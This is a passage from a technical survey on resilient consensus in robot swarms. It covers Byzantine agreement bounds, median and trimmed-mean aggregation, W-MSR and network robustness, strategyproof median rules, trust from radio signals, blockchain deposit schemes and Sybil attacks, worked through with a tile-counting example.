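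The mean of n reports is a simple case of the same algebra. Every member measures the same quantity, so H is a column of ones and Hc adds the same amount c to every report. This leaves the spread among the reports unchanged, as a shared shock would.

### Telling different members different things

The tests described so far assume that everyone sees the same reports. In a group without a centre, a Byzantine agent can send different values to different members.

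Suppose that two honest robots and one liar repeatedly average all three of their values. Both honest robots start at 0.75. The liar always tells one of them 0 and the other 1, so their estimates a and b settle where

a = (a + b + 0)/3 and b = (a + b + 1)/3,

which gives a = 0.33 and b = 0.67. They started in perfect agreement, but the liar can keep them a third apart indefinitely.

Honest members can prevent this if they first agree on what each member reported. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave this task its name and described it with a story. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. In a swarm, each member takes the commander's role when it sends its own report.

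With three generals and one traitor, the problem has no solution if the generals can only send ordinary messages. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 claims that the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders. He must attack if the commander is loyal, so he must attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who receives the order to retreat must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

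Lamport and colleagues extend this result to larger groups. Suppose that some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of f of the imaginary ones. A single traitor among the three would control only f parts, which the method could handle, so the three would have solved a problem that has no solution. Coping with f traitors therefore requires

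n ≥ 3f + 1.

A swarm of 20 can tolerate at most six Byzantine robots by this standard. If every robot had to tell all the others the same thing, the honest robots would receive identical reports, and a majority vote would be safe with up to nine liars, provided the honest robots all favoured the same option. Requiring only approximate agreement would not raise the limit of six, because the same bound applies even if the lieutenants only need to attack within ten minutes of each other.

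Four generals can cope with one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, who each tell the other two what they received and then obey the majority. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal one still has two true copies of the order and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants end up with the same three orders and make the same choice. Coping with more traitors takes more rounds of relaying, and the number of messages grows quickly. Lamport and colleagues' method needs up to 120 messages to settle one order among seven generals when two may be traitors.

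Signatures remove the need for n ≥ 3f + 1. If nobody can forge a signature or alter a signed order, Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order from a loyal commander. The lieutenants can also catch a commander who signs two conflicting orders by comparing them. The loyal lieutenants pass on every signed order they receive, so they all end up with the same set and can apply the same rule to choose one. Three generals can then cope with one traitor, and larger groups can cope with any number. The messages must still arrive, and loyal generals' signing keys must stay secret.

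A signature proves who sent a report, but not that the report is true. If six of 20 robots sign a report of 0 and send it to everyone, while the other 14 report 0.75, all honest robots will agree on the same 20 values, but the mean will be 0.525. Agreement keeps the false reports from causing disagreement among the honest robots, but the group still needs a way to combine the values that resists false reports.

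### Accidents that resemble attacks

A shared cause can push errors in the same direction without any plan. If k faulty members have errors of size τ with pairwise correlation ρ, the mean typically shifts by

τ√(k(1 + (k − 1)ρ))/n.

If k of a group's n members report errors with standard deviation τ and pairwise correlation ρ, the resulting error in the group's average has standard deviation (τ/n)√(k + k(k−1)ρ). This equals the result for independent faults when ρ = 0 and for a coordinated attack when ρ = 1. For nine faulty members with ρ = 0.5, it is 6.7τ/n, compared with 3τ/n for independent faults and 9τ/n for an attack. An observer who sees only one round of reports may therefore be unable to distinguish a strongly correlated accident from an attack.

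Some accidents also produce identical false reports. In the panels that Acharya and colleagues studied, software assigned the lowest score, zero, whenever it could not read the format of a judge's output. This affected 3.4% of outputs on average on one set of test questions, and 33% of the smallest judge's outputs on the multilingual part of that set. When it happens to several judges on the same question, their scores match exactly, although nobody has tried to manipulate the result. Similarly, the two frozen sensors on flight 888T agreed closely enough to make the one that still worked appear faulty.

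Even a hardware fault can give different members different values. Lamport and colleagues describe a faulty component that sends a weak signal along a wire. Some processors read the signal as 0 and others as 1, so connecting every processor to the same wire doesn't guarantee that they all receive the same value. The processors then need a Byzantine agreement procedure even if there is no attacker.

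Unlike an attacker, a broken sensor does not adapt to the defence. Suppose that the true value is 0.75 and a filter rejects any report more than 0.10 from the current mean. If 60% of the sensors are stuck at 0.66 and the rest report the true value, the mean settles at 0.6 × 0.66 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.696. This is 0.054 too low, but the error grows no further because the filter still accepts the honest reports. If the same 60% instead always report 0.09 below the current mean, the gap between the mean and the honest reports grows past 0.10. The filter then rejects the honest reports, and the mean keeps falling.

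Engineers can learn a good deal about how a filter will handle accidental failures by testing it on recordings of earlier ones, because a stuck sensor gives the same readings whichever filter they install. Recordings of earlier attacks are a weaker test, because an attacker who learns how the new filter works can choose different reports.

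## Medians, trimming and other rules that discount extremes

A filter that compares reports with a running mean fails when false reports shift the mean toward their own values. A group can instead rank its reports by size and give little or no weight to the highest and lowest. An attacker then gains little from a wildly false report, and the damage depends mainly on how many reports are false.

### Three rules applied to seven readings

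Suppose seven tile-counting robots report 0.66, 0.70, 0.73, 0.75, 0.77, 0.80 and 0.84. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 0.75. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of reports from each end and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end also gives 0.75 here.

If some of the robots report 0 instead, the result falls most when they are the robots with the highest readings, so the table replaces readings starting with the highest.

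| False reports of 0 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0 |

Trimming removes a single 0, but the estimate still falls a little because the rule also drops an honest 0.80 from the other end. A second 0 remains after trimming and lowers the estimate by 0.15, because it is one of five reports. It would lower the plain mean, where it is one of seven, by 0.11. The median stays within the range of the honest reports until the false reports form a majority, and then it drops to 0.

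If an attacker can make false values as large as they like, a trimmed mean that drops the k highest and k lowest reports breaks down at k + 1 false reports. With seven reports and one dropped from each end, the breakdown point is 2/7 for the trimmed mean, compared with 1/7 for the mean and 4/7 for the median. In a large group, the trimmed mean's breakdown point approaches the fraction of reports dropped from each end.

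### The price of using a median

When every report is honest and the errors follow a bell curve, the median is less precise than the mean. Its variance in a large group is

πσ²/(2n),

which is 57% more than the mean's σ²/n. The median of 157 reports is therefore about as precise as the mean of 100. For 20 tile-counting robots, the standard deviation would rise from 0.022 to about 0.028.

The median also has a bias under attack, although a limited one. Suppose that a fraction ε of the reports are false and all lie above the honest ones. Half of all reports must lie below the median, and all of those are honest. They make up a share 1/(2(1 − ε)) of the honest reports, so the median moves up by

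σΦ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

When 10% of reports are false and all lie above the median (ε = 0.10), 55.6% of honest reports fall below the median, which is then 0.14σ too high. This shift does not depend on the size of the group. On the tile floor it is 0.014, which exceeds the median's random error in groups of more than about 80 robots. More extreme lies do not increase the shift, because any report above the median has the same effect. If 10% of the robots report 0 on a floor that is 75% white, the mean falls by 0.075 but the median by only 0.014.

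This 0.14σ is also the unavoidable error that the previous section derived for 10% false reports. In a large group whose honest reports follow a bell curve, no other rule has a smaller worst-case error than the median. A trimmed mean can come close, however, and it loses less precision when everyone is honest:

| Rule (large group) | Breakdown point | Variance on clean data, relative to the mean | Largest shift with 10% false reports |
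|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1 | Unlimited |
| Trimmed mean, 10% off each end | 10% | 1.06 | 0.21σ |
| Trimmed mean, 25% off each end | 25% | 1.20 | 0.15σ |
| Median | 50% | 1.57 | 0.14σ |

Trimming 25% from each end is a good choice when the designer is confident that fewer than a quarter of the reports are false. The median is safer if that share could be higher.

### Trimming among neighbours

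A robot that hears only from a few neighbours can't rank the reports of the whole swarm, but it can trim the values it receives. W-MSR, short for weighted-mean-subsequence-reduced, adds this step to the linear consensus protocol. It has one setting, F, the number of lying neighbours that each member should be able to withstand. Usevitch and Panagou (2017), in *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, set out the procedure. Take F = 1 and a robot whose own value is 0.74:

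1. The robot lists its neighbours' values. Here they are 0.00, 0.70, 0.72, 0.76 and 0.81, and the first is false.
2. It drops the F highest of the values above its own, and the F lowest of those below. If one side has F values or fewer, it drops them all. Here it drops 0.81 and 0.00.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own: (0.70 + 0.72 + 0.74 + 0.76)/4 = 0.73.

Plain averaging would have given 0.62. A robot never drops its own value, so one that held 0.83 would have no higher value to drop. It would discard only the 0.00 and move to 0.76.

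The robot does not need to identify the liar, because any false value it keeps must fall between two honest ones. If the liar reported 0.71 instead of 0.00, for example, the robot would drop 0.70 and 0.81 and keep the false value. If a surviving false value is above the robot's own, the robot has dropped F others that are at least as high. At most F neighbours lie, and one of them sent the surviving value, so at least one of the dropped values was honest. The same argument applies to false values below the robot's own. Honest values can therefore never leave the range they started in.

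### Well-connected networks that never agree

Members' values can stay within a range without reaching agreement. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes a network in which W-MSR makes no progress toward agreement even if every member is honest. With 20 robots, the network has two teams of ten, and each robot is linked to the other nine in its team and to one partner in the other team. By the usual measure this network is very well connected, because an attacker would have to remove ten robots to split it.

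Suppose one team holds 0.70, the other holds 0.80, and F = 1. Each robot receives nine values equal to its own and one that differs. It drops the one that differs, so no robot ever changes its value. Plain averaging with equal weights would bring all 20 robots to 0.75.

The network fails because each robot receives too little information from outside its own team. A network is called r-robust if, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of members, at least one group contains a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. The two-team network is only 1-robust because each robot has just one neighbour outside its team.

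Zhang and colleagues restate the main theorem, that W-MSR brings the honest members to agreement in any (2F + 1)-robust network if no honest member has more than F misbehaving neighbours. The number 2F + 1 comes from comparing the honest members that currently hold the highest value with those that hold the lowest. Robustness means that in at least one of these groups, say the highest, some member has at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside the group. At most F of them misbehave, so at least F + 1 send honest values lower than its own. The member drops only F of the values below its own, so at least one remains and pulls its value down.

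If all 20 robots hear each other, the network is 10-robust, and the theorem guarantees agreement with up to four liars. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Usevitch and Panagou give an exact condition, (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness, for a whole group containing F liars who each tell everyone the same thing. It depends on how many members have enough outside neighbours, not just on whether one does. Twenty fully connected robots meet it for up to nine liars.

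The limit that applies can depend on how members communicate. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022), in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control*, point out that an attacker with a separate link to each neighbour can send them conflicting values, while a wireless broadcast delivers the same value to all of them.

Networks like the two teams are probably uncommon unless someone designs them or their members cluster. Zhang and colleagues prove that in large random networks, where each possible link exists with the same probability, r-robustness appears at the same density of links as r-fold connectivity, about (ln n + (r − 1) ln ln n)/n. For a thousand members and F = 1, this gives about 11 neighbours each, compared with seven for a network that is only connected.

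Checking whether a particular network is r-robust is much harder. Zhang and colleagues show that this problem is coNP-complete for r of 2 or more, so no known method is fast for every large network. The number of pairs of groups to compare roughly triples with each added member and reaches billions in a network of 20.

### A safe value that may still be wrong

Even when the network is robust enough, the theorem guarantees only that the honest members will agree on a value between their lowest and highest starting values. Saulnier, Zhou and colleagues (2022) call this a safe value in *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs*. It need not equal the honest members' mean or be close to the truth.

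An attacker can choose where in the range the group ends up. Saulnier and colleagues simulated 20 robots in a circle. One was a liar linked to all the others, and each honest robot had only two honest neighbours. The honest robots started from the same values in both runs, but they agreed on 5.4 when the liar kept sending 4 and on 9.5 when it kept sending 11.

The robots all dropped the lie in every round, but the harm came from the honest value they dropped with it. Suppose a robot at 0.75 has honest neighbours at 0.70 and 0.80. If the liar sends 0, the robot drops 0 and 0.80 and moves down to 0.725. If the liar sends 1, it drops 1 and 0.70 and moves up to 0.775. Over many rounds, these small steps carry the whole group towards one end of the range.

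On the tile floor, 20 honest readings would typically run from about 0.56 to 0.94. The guarantee therefore allows an error of nearly 0.20, as large as the error in the worst honest reading. W-MSR is for groups that can't collect all their reports in one place. A group whose members all receive the same reports would do better to take a single median, because one liar among 20 members shifts it by less than 0.01 on average.

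### Choosing F, and losing rare information

Someone has to choose F before knowing how many members will lie. Saulnier and colleagues simulated 100 robots and two liars to show what happens if the choice is wrong. In one version, robots exchanged values with their Voronoi neighbours, the robots whose Voronoi cells touch their own. A robot's Voronoi cell is the area closer to it than to any other robot. In the other, each robot also heard from its neighbours' neighbours.

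With F = 1, the sparser network reached a safe value, probably because no honest robot had both liars as neighbours. In the denser network, the honest robots drifted towards one liar's value. The extra links would have made the network more robust with the right setting, but here they exposed more robots to both liars. With F = 2, the denser network worked, but in the sparser one, a robot with only two neighbours discarded both their values every round and never moved.

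Trimming also removes information that only a few honest members have. In the earlier example of the repainted floor, the other 19 robots would no longer adopt the new white fraction that one robot reported, because under W-MSR with F = 1 they would drop its report every time.

Saulnier and colleagues encountered this problem when simulated robots mapped a hallway and a liar reported that part of it was blocked. With plain averaging, the robots accepted the false report and left the top of the hallway unexplored. With W-MSR they mapped all of it, but the robot the researchers followed took 26 rounds instead of 13 to class its map as complete. A claim about any spot could spread only after more than one robot had measured it, and the robots tended to bunch together as they explored the last unknown areas. For a task such as tracking a target that only one robot can see, W-MSR would need extra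 robots to watch the same target.

### How many links a robust network needs

Every member of an r-robust network must have at least r neighbours, so meeting the (2F + 1)-robust condition for even one liar requires at least three neighbours per member. The tile-counting robots had an average of 2.4 others in range, too few to meet the condition at any one moment, although a moving robot meets others over time. The next section covers how W-MSR performs on robots.

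*Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) proves that an r-robust network of any size has at least 3r(r − 1)/2 links. Substituting r = 2F + 1, where F is the number of liars, gives a minimum of 3F(2F + 1) links, which is 9 for one liar, 30 for two and 234 for six. Large networks need more because every member must have at least r neighbours.

They also show how to build networks that reach the highest possible robustness with the fewest links. For 30 members, the highest r-robustness takes 323 links, about a quarter fewer than the 435 in a network where every member is linked to every other. But meeting the exact condition for withstanding the maximum of 14 liars who tell everyone the same thing takes 428 links, only seven fewer than the full network.

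A network with the minimum number of links can fail to reach agreement if it loses even one. In simulations with nine or ten members, two of whom sent different values to different neighbours, the honest members reached agreement, but they failed to when Lee and Panagou removed a single link. A swarm whose radio links come and go would need spare ones, which would offset some of the reduction in links.

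Saulnier and colleagues prove that Voronoi networks always have a certain robustness, so nobody has to check each one. Links between Voronoi neighbours are enough to withstand one robot sending false reports in the whole group, and adding links to neighbours' neighbours raises this to two. A robot has fewer than six Voronoi neighbours on average, however large the group is, so these networks suit robots that have to spread out.

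### When most members share the error

Rules that discount extremes rely on the middle reports being about right. Suppose four of seven robots work in shadow and read 0.59, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.61, while the other three correctly read 0.74, 0.75 and 0.76. The median is 0.61, which is further from the true value of 0.75 than the mean of 0.66, because the correct readings are the extremes. Flight 888T had a small version of this problem when two frozen sensors made the working one look like the outlier.

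If every member has the same error, their ranking contains no sign of it. Adding 0.05 to every report leaves the order unchanged and raises the mean, the trimmed mean and the median by 0.05 each. In the model with a shared shock, the variance of the median in a large group is therefore

ρσ² + 1.57(1 − ρ)σ²/n,

assuming that all errors follow a bell curve. The first term is the same as for the mean, and the second is larger. With ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation for 20 robots is about 0.041 for the median and 0.038 for the mean.

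W-MSR has the same weakness. If bright light makes every honest robot read between 0.80 and 0.90 on a floor that is 75% white, the guarantee that they will agree on a value in that range means they cannot agree on the correct value, 0.75.

Shared errors also reduce the number of lies a system can tolerate. If 30% of a group reads too low because of a common fault, attackers need to control only a little over 20% to make low reports the majority. A designer who allows for up to half the reports being false should therefore count both lies and honest mistakes in the same direction toward that limit.

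### Reporters who want a particular result

A member may also report falsely because it cares about the outcome. Suppose three people share an office, and Ana wants the heating at 18 degrees, Ben at 20 and Cleo at 25. Their preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has one favourite temperature and likes the result less the further it moves from that temperature in either direction.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo want a room at 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and the thermostat uses the mean of their requests. Honest requests give 21 degrees, but Cleo can get 25 by asking for 37 if the others stay honest. If the thermostat accepts only requests from 15 to 30 and all three exaggerate, Ana and Ben end up asking for 15 and Cleo for 30, which gives a mean of 20. None of them then gains by changing their request, because Ana and Cleo are already at the limits and Ben has the temperature he wants.

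If the thermostat uses the median, honest requests give 20 degrees, and nobody gains by exaggerating. If Cleo asks for 37, the median stays at 20. She can change it only by asking for less than 20, which makes the room colder. Ana, who wants a colder room, can only make it warmer, and Ben already has his favourite temperature. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that this holds for any number of people with single-peaked preferences. He also showed that, among rules that use only people's reported favourites and treat everyone alike, the only ones that never reward a false report take the median of the reports together with some values fixed in advance.

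The result depends on the shape of the preferences. Suppose Cleo likes 25 best but would rather have 18 than 20, because at 18 the heating stays off and costs nothing. Her preferences have two peaks, and she gains by asking for 18 instead of 25, which moves the median from 20 to 18.

Moulin's result also assumes that each person sends one report. If Cleo adds two false identities, the requests become 18, 20, 25, 25 and 25, and the median is 25. The result does not carry over to repeated trimming either. The liar in Saulnier and colleagues' circle raised the agreed value from 5.4 to 9.5 by sending 11 instead of 4, so a member that wanted a high value could gain by exaggerating.

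Moulin's theorem gives no reason to expect honesty from an attacker who only wants to spoil the result, because such an attacker has no favourite value. Honest reports can also rest on wrong beliefs. If Ana, Ben and Cleo all trust a thermometer that reads two degrees too high, the median of their honest reports sets the room two degrees too cold.

### Evidence from the radio signal

The rules so far judge a report only by comparing it with other reports. In a robot swarm, the radio signal that carries a report can provide separate evidence. If messages from five supposed robots all arrive along the same paths, for example, they may well come from a single transmitter.

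Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, build a consensus protocol on such evidence. Each message comes with a trust value between 0 and 1, and a value above ½ suggests a legitimate sender. A single value is unreliable, so the robot subtracts ½ from each and keeps a running total for every neighbour. It counts a neighbour's reports only while that total is zero or more. If the trust values differ from ½ by E on average, in the right direction, the probability of misjudging a neighbour after t messages is at most

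e^(−2E²t).

Early on, a robot will still trust some liars, so it also holds on to its own first reading. Its next value is

x(t+1) = λₜ x(0) + (1 − λₜ) × (the average of its own and its trusted neighbours' values),

where λₜ starts high and falls towards zero. If λₜ falls slowly, the robots end up closer to the average they would have reached without any liars, but they take longer to agree. If it falls quickly, they agree sooner but early lies do more damage.

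Unlike W-MSR, this protocol needs neither a value for F nor a dense network. Ballotta and colleagues prove that the legitimate robots reach agreement despite any number of malicious ones, as long as the trust values are right on average and the legitimate robots can reach each other without relaying messages through malicious ones. The protocol can therefore tolerate a malicious majority, which no rule that only ranks values can do.

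The evidence for the protocol comes from simulations in which two platoons of five vehicles had to agree on a common speed while three malicious vehicles kept sending a false one. Ballotta and colleagues drew the trust values at random from distributions that average 0.60 for legitimate vehicles and 0.43 for malicious ones. With signals this weak, the bound above guarantees an error rate below 1% only after about 230 messages from a legitimate vehicle and 450 from a malicious one. Actual errors should stop sooner because the bound is cautious. An earlier method collects trust values for a fixed time before it starts averaging. In the simulations, when that method started averaging only a few rounds too early, its error was much larger than the new protocol's.

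With real radios, a wall that always distorts one honest robot's signal could keep its trust values below ½, and more messages would then strengthen its neighbours' mistaken conclusion that it is untrustworthy. Tests of the signal also reveal little about whether a message is accurate. A genuine robot with a faulty light sensor transmits from a genuine radio, so its neighbours would probably trust it and keep including its false readings in their averages.

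## Experiments with lying robots, forged identities and deposits

A group based mainly at the Université Libre de Bruxelles has spent several years testing another defence against lying robots, using variants of the tile-counting task. The main idea is to require a deposit with every report and refund it only if the report is credible.

In *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology*, Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2018) had twenty simulated robots decide which colour covered more of the floor. White tiles covered 66% of the easy floors and 52% of the hard ones. The robots recorded their votes in a shared ledger, and a program stored there excluded robots whose behaviour was inconsistent. When the swarm included Byzantine robots, this approach did clearly better than an established voting method. Later experiments replaced this simple choice with an estimate of the white fraction,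 which gives a lying robot more ways to mislead the swarm.

### Three procedures, one floor

In the 2020 simulations, Strobel and colleagues placed 20 robots on a floor that was 75% white. They programmed between zero and seven of the robots to always report 0 and ran each setting 40 times for 1,000 seconds. The robots combined their reports by linear consensus, by W-MSR with F = 2, or through a shared ledger.

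Under linear consensus, a single liar raised the honest robots' error by a median of more than 10 percentage points, and more liars raised it further. W-MSR tolerated up to three liars, but beyond that its error rose quickly. The ledger's error hardly changed as the number of liars increased.

W-MSR probably did well at first because robots had few others in range. With F = 2, a robot that hears only a few neighbours may discard nearly all their reports and rely on its own reading. The protection can fail when a robot hears more than two liars in the same 45 seconds, which becomes more likely as the number of liars grows.

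Part of W-MSR's decline comes from how Strobel and colleagues measured the error. They took the estimate of one robot picked at random at the end of a run, because a real operator might recover only one. With seven liars, the chance of picking a liar is 35%. This adds 0.35 × 75, or about 26 points, to the average error of both consensus procedures, even if every honest robot is exactly right. With the ledger, even the liars store the shared estimate, so it doesn't matter which robot the operator recovers.

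### How the deposits work

The ledger is a blockchain, a record that every robot stores and updates when it meets another robot. Robots add reports to it in blocks, and each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can quietly change an old report. If two parts of the swarm lose touch and their records diverge, they keep the longer one when they meet again. Every robot also runs the same program on the ledger, called a smart contract, which computes the swarm's estimate and handles the payments:

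1. A robot signs its report and sends it to the contract with a deposit of 40 tokens.
2. Once the contract has 20 reports, it compares each with the current estimate and accepts those within 0.20 of it. In the first round there is no estimate yet, so it accepts everything.
3. It divides all the deposits equally among the robots whose reports it accepted. They get their own 40 tokens back plus a share of what the others lost.
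4. It updates the estimate with the accepted reports.
5. A robot whose reports keep failing the test loses 40 tokens each time, until it can no longer afford to report.

For example, if 16 robots report and the contract rejects three, the 640 tokens go to the other 13, who receive about 49 each.

Robots also need a way to earn their first deposit. In the 2020 version, they earned five tokens for each block they added by solving a computational puzzle. The average robot earned 11.25 tokens in 45 seconds. A liar that lost every deposit could still earn enough to send a report about every 160 seconds, while an honest robot could send one every 45 seconds. The deposits made false reports less frequent but did not stop them, so the outlier test still had to catch the rest.

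### A bad first round

The outlier test compares reports with an estimate that the liars helped produce. If each of the 20 robots sends one of the first 20 reports and seven of them report 0, the first estimate is about 0.49. The contract then rejects further reports of 0, but also any reading above 0.69. If honest readings scatter around 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.10, about three quarters of them fail the test, and each failure costs the sender 40 tokens. By this calculation, six liars are enough to put a perfectly accurate report outside the tolerance.

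The estimate can still recover, because the low honest readings that pass are above its current value and raise it. But the recovery is slow, and in the example the second round raises the estimate by only about 0.02.

This matters if the swarm decides for itself when to stop. In another set of simulations, Strobel and colleagues ended the run once the estimate changed by less than 0.02 between rounds. With seven liars, the mean error was then about 20 points, much higher than in the 1,000-second runs. The slow recovery would explain this, since the estimate can change that little between rounds before it has converged. Neither consensus procedure was a better alternative, since a swarm with a stubborn robot can agree only on that robot's value.

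Honest readings can also look extreme when the floor's colors are unevenly distributed. Strobel and colleagues repeated the comparison with all the black tiles on the left quarter of the floor and the white ones on the rest. A robot that spent 45 seconds on the left then honestly reported 0, the same value a liar would report. Without liars, linear consensus was now the most accurate of the three methods, while W-MSR had an error of about 10 points. The ledger also lost accuracy by rejecting honest reports, but its error stayed roughly constant as liars joined, so it was still the better choice if several robots might lie.

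Even on the mixed floor, the ledger's estimate was slightly too high when no robot lied. White fractions cannot exceed 1, so readings from honest robots can fall further below 0.75 than above it, and the test rejects more of the low ones. A few reports of 0 in the first round offset this bias, which is why adding a small number of liars sometimes reduced the error.

A sudden change in the surroundings could cause a worse failure. Strobel and colleagues point out that if every tile switched colour, the contract might reject all new readings and never correct its estimate. They suggest always accepting a minimum number of reports, even outliers. That would help the swarm detect a real change but also guarantee the liars some influence.

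### One robot with many identities

All the rules discussed so far for resisting liars assume that each member counts once. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many members. Strobel and colleagues credit John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) with arguing that a network without a trusted authority cannot stop a member from creating as many identities as it likes.

Suppose that a swarm has m honest robots and one attacker with s identities. The false share of the reports is s/(m + s). If a rule fails once that share reaches b, the attacker needs

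s ≥ bm/(1 − b)

identities. Against 19 honest robots, 19 identities are enough to match them in a majority vote or a median. Ten are enough to break the requirement that n be at least 3f + 1, and W-MSR with F = 2 loses its guarantee if a robot hears three. Since a new identity costs almost nothing, no rule that relies on counting members is safe, however cautious its threshold.

In the simulations of this attack, each malicious robot created a new identity every second and used it to report 0. Honest robots accepted one message per identity in each 45-second phase and kept only the latest 19. A single attacker in range could therefore fill most of a robot's memory, and one was enough to defeat both linear consensus and W-MSR. For example, if 17 of the 19 messages report 0, and the other two and the robot's own reading are 0.75, linear consensus gives 0.11. W-MSR drops two of the zeros and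 gives 0.125.

The ledger resisted the attack because a new identity starts with no tokens. An attacker could split its tokens among many identities, but that would not let it send more reports. It also couldn't send reports in an honest robot's name without that robot's signing key.

Deposits limit a robot's influence by its tokens instead of its identities, so the protection depends on how robots get tokens. In the 2020 design, a robot with a faster processor solved more puzzles and could make deposits for more reports. An intruder with more computing power than the rest of the swarm combined could decide which reports entered the ledger. Giving every robot a list of approved signing keys before deployment would take less computation, but then no robot could join later, and whoever issues the list would become a single point of failure.

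### Physical robots and a basic income

The 2023 experiments, also by Strobel and colleagues, moved the ledger onto real robots. Each was a small wheeled machine with a cheap single-board computer, and robots could exchange data only within 10 cm of each other. The floor was now 25% white. The robots took turns adding blocks instead of solving puzzles, under a protocol that works as long as most members of an approved list are honest.

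Because the robots could not earn tokens by solving puzzles, the contract paid each one a basic income of 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. These payments let every robot take part at first, but they soon became so rare that a robot could keep reporting only if the contract accepted its reports. In ten-hour simulations with 24 robots, six of which always reported 0, each liar sent about five reports in the first hour and about two over the remaining nine. The honest robots reported more and more often, partly because they collected the liars' lost deposits.

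Strobel and colleagues ran each setting five times with real robots and 20 times in simulation. With 24 robots, up to nine of which always reported 0, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. With nine liars, a plain average of the same kind of data would be off by about 9.4 points (9/24 × 25), and the measured error of the plain average rose roughly in line with the number of liars. In simulation, liars that sent random values did about as little harm as those that sent 0.

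The liars slowed the swarm down because it had to wait longer for enough acceptable reports. Larger swarms did not suffer much from this delay. In simulations, Strobel and colleagues enlarged the floor in proportion to the swarm, and the time to reach an estimate less than doubled between eight robots and 120. The median error stayed below 3 points in swarms of up to 120 robots, a quarter of them liars.

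The ledger also worked when robots were rarely in contact. On the largest physical floor, each of the eight robots had on average only 0.24 others in range, while the condition for W-MSR requires three neighbours to tolerate even one liar. The ledger stores reports until robots meet, so the swarm doesn't need to be well connected at any one moment.

The experiments compared the ledger only with a plain average, not with a trimmed average or a median. A false report of 0 was also closer to the true value than in 2020, missing it by 25 points instead of 75. The small errors show that the system worked on real robots, but not that the swarm needed a ledger to achieve them.

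Deposits penalise inaccuracy whatever its cause, so they can penalise honest robots too. In one ten-hour simulation, two of the 18 honest robots received far fewer tokens than the others because their first estimates, based on only a few sightings, failed the outlier test. Robots spend their tokens on reports as soon as they have enough, so these two also contributed less data. A robot whose first estimates are inaccurate by chance may take a long time to recover.

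The ledger used a moderate amount of computing resources. In a separate test on eight real robots, it raised the average processor load from about 5% to 31%. Memory use was about 25% without the ledger and reached 40.5% after an hour with it. After ten simulated hours with 120 robots, the ledger took up 73.6 MB, a small fraction of a 16 GB memory card. Delay is a more serious limitation, because new blocks are at least 15 seconds apart, which makes the ledger unsuitable for steering or avoiding collisions.

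Membership was fixed before each run, which matters partly because the contract pays a basic income to every registered identity. In a swarm that anyone could join, an attacker could register many identities and collect the income for each. Strobel and colleagues suggest paying it only to founding members and letting newcomers borrow tokens from members who vouch for them, but they did not test this.

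### Liars who stay inside the tolerance

None of the lying robots in these experiments adjusted their reports to pass the outlier test. Strobel and colleagues considered an attacker that listens to other reports and keeps its own just inside the tolerance. They expected it to do little damage, because each lie would be small and honest robots would normally outnumber the liars. As a further defence, they proposed that robots first submit only a digital fingerprint of their report and reveal the number once every robot has done so. That would hide the other reports in the current round, but to stay inside the tolerance an attacker needs only the estimate from the previous round, which every robot can read.

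Zakir and colleagues tested this attack in an open swarm, which robots can join during the task. On a floor of 15.4 square metres, 12 honest robots estimated the white fraction poorly, but the error fell towards zero as honest newcomers brought their number up to 30. However, nobody checks whether newcomers are honest.

The 2023 filter still found the right value when robots that always reported 0 joined an honest swarm of eight, one every two minutes. It failed against robots that reported 0.09 below the current estimate. The filter accepted these reports because they were within its tolerance of 0.10, and they pulled the estimate towards 0, as the earlier filter calculation predicts once liars make up a large enough share of the swarm. The tiles also lay in clusters, which made honest readings vary more and the task harder than before.

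The filter also failed when half of the first eight robots reported 0, even though every later arrival was honest. With a true value of 0.25, the first estimate would be about 0.125. An honest report of 0.25 and a false report of 0 are then equally far outside the tolerance. In the simulations the estimate fell towards 0, perhaps partly because some honest robots had seen mostly black tiles. Once the estimate is near 0, the filter accepts the liars' reports and rejects almost all others. Under the token rules, honest robots then lose their deposits to the liars.

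Strobel and colleagues give the tolerance in the 2023 contract as 0.2, but Zakir and colleagues give it as 0.1. The smaller number fits the 2023 results better. With nine of 24 robots reporting 0, the first estimate would be about 0.156. With a tolerance of 0.2, the contract would keep accepting reports of 0, and the estimate would probably stay about nine points too low, but the measured median error was below 2.2 points. If the tolerance was 0.2, something else must have removed the liars' influence.

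### Voting robots out

Zakir and colleagues replaced the fixed filter with a vote. About every eight minutes, each robot examines the others' recent reports and lists the robots it suspects. It first looks for three or more robots whose reports are nearly identical, which may be a sign of collusion. If it finds none, it looks for outliers, using a limit that widens when reports vary more. Voting begins once half the swarm, and at least five robots, have asked for it. The contract then removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists and has at least five votes against it.

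Robots can keep their detection methods private, so an attacker cannot read the limit from the contract. Newcomers start on probation and cannot vote until they have contributed a set number of valid reports. Zakir and colleagues compared probation periods of one and ten reports against liars that always reported 0 and liars that reported 0.09 below the estimate. Once liars could vote, they accused the honest robots closest to the mean.

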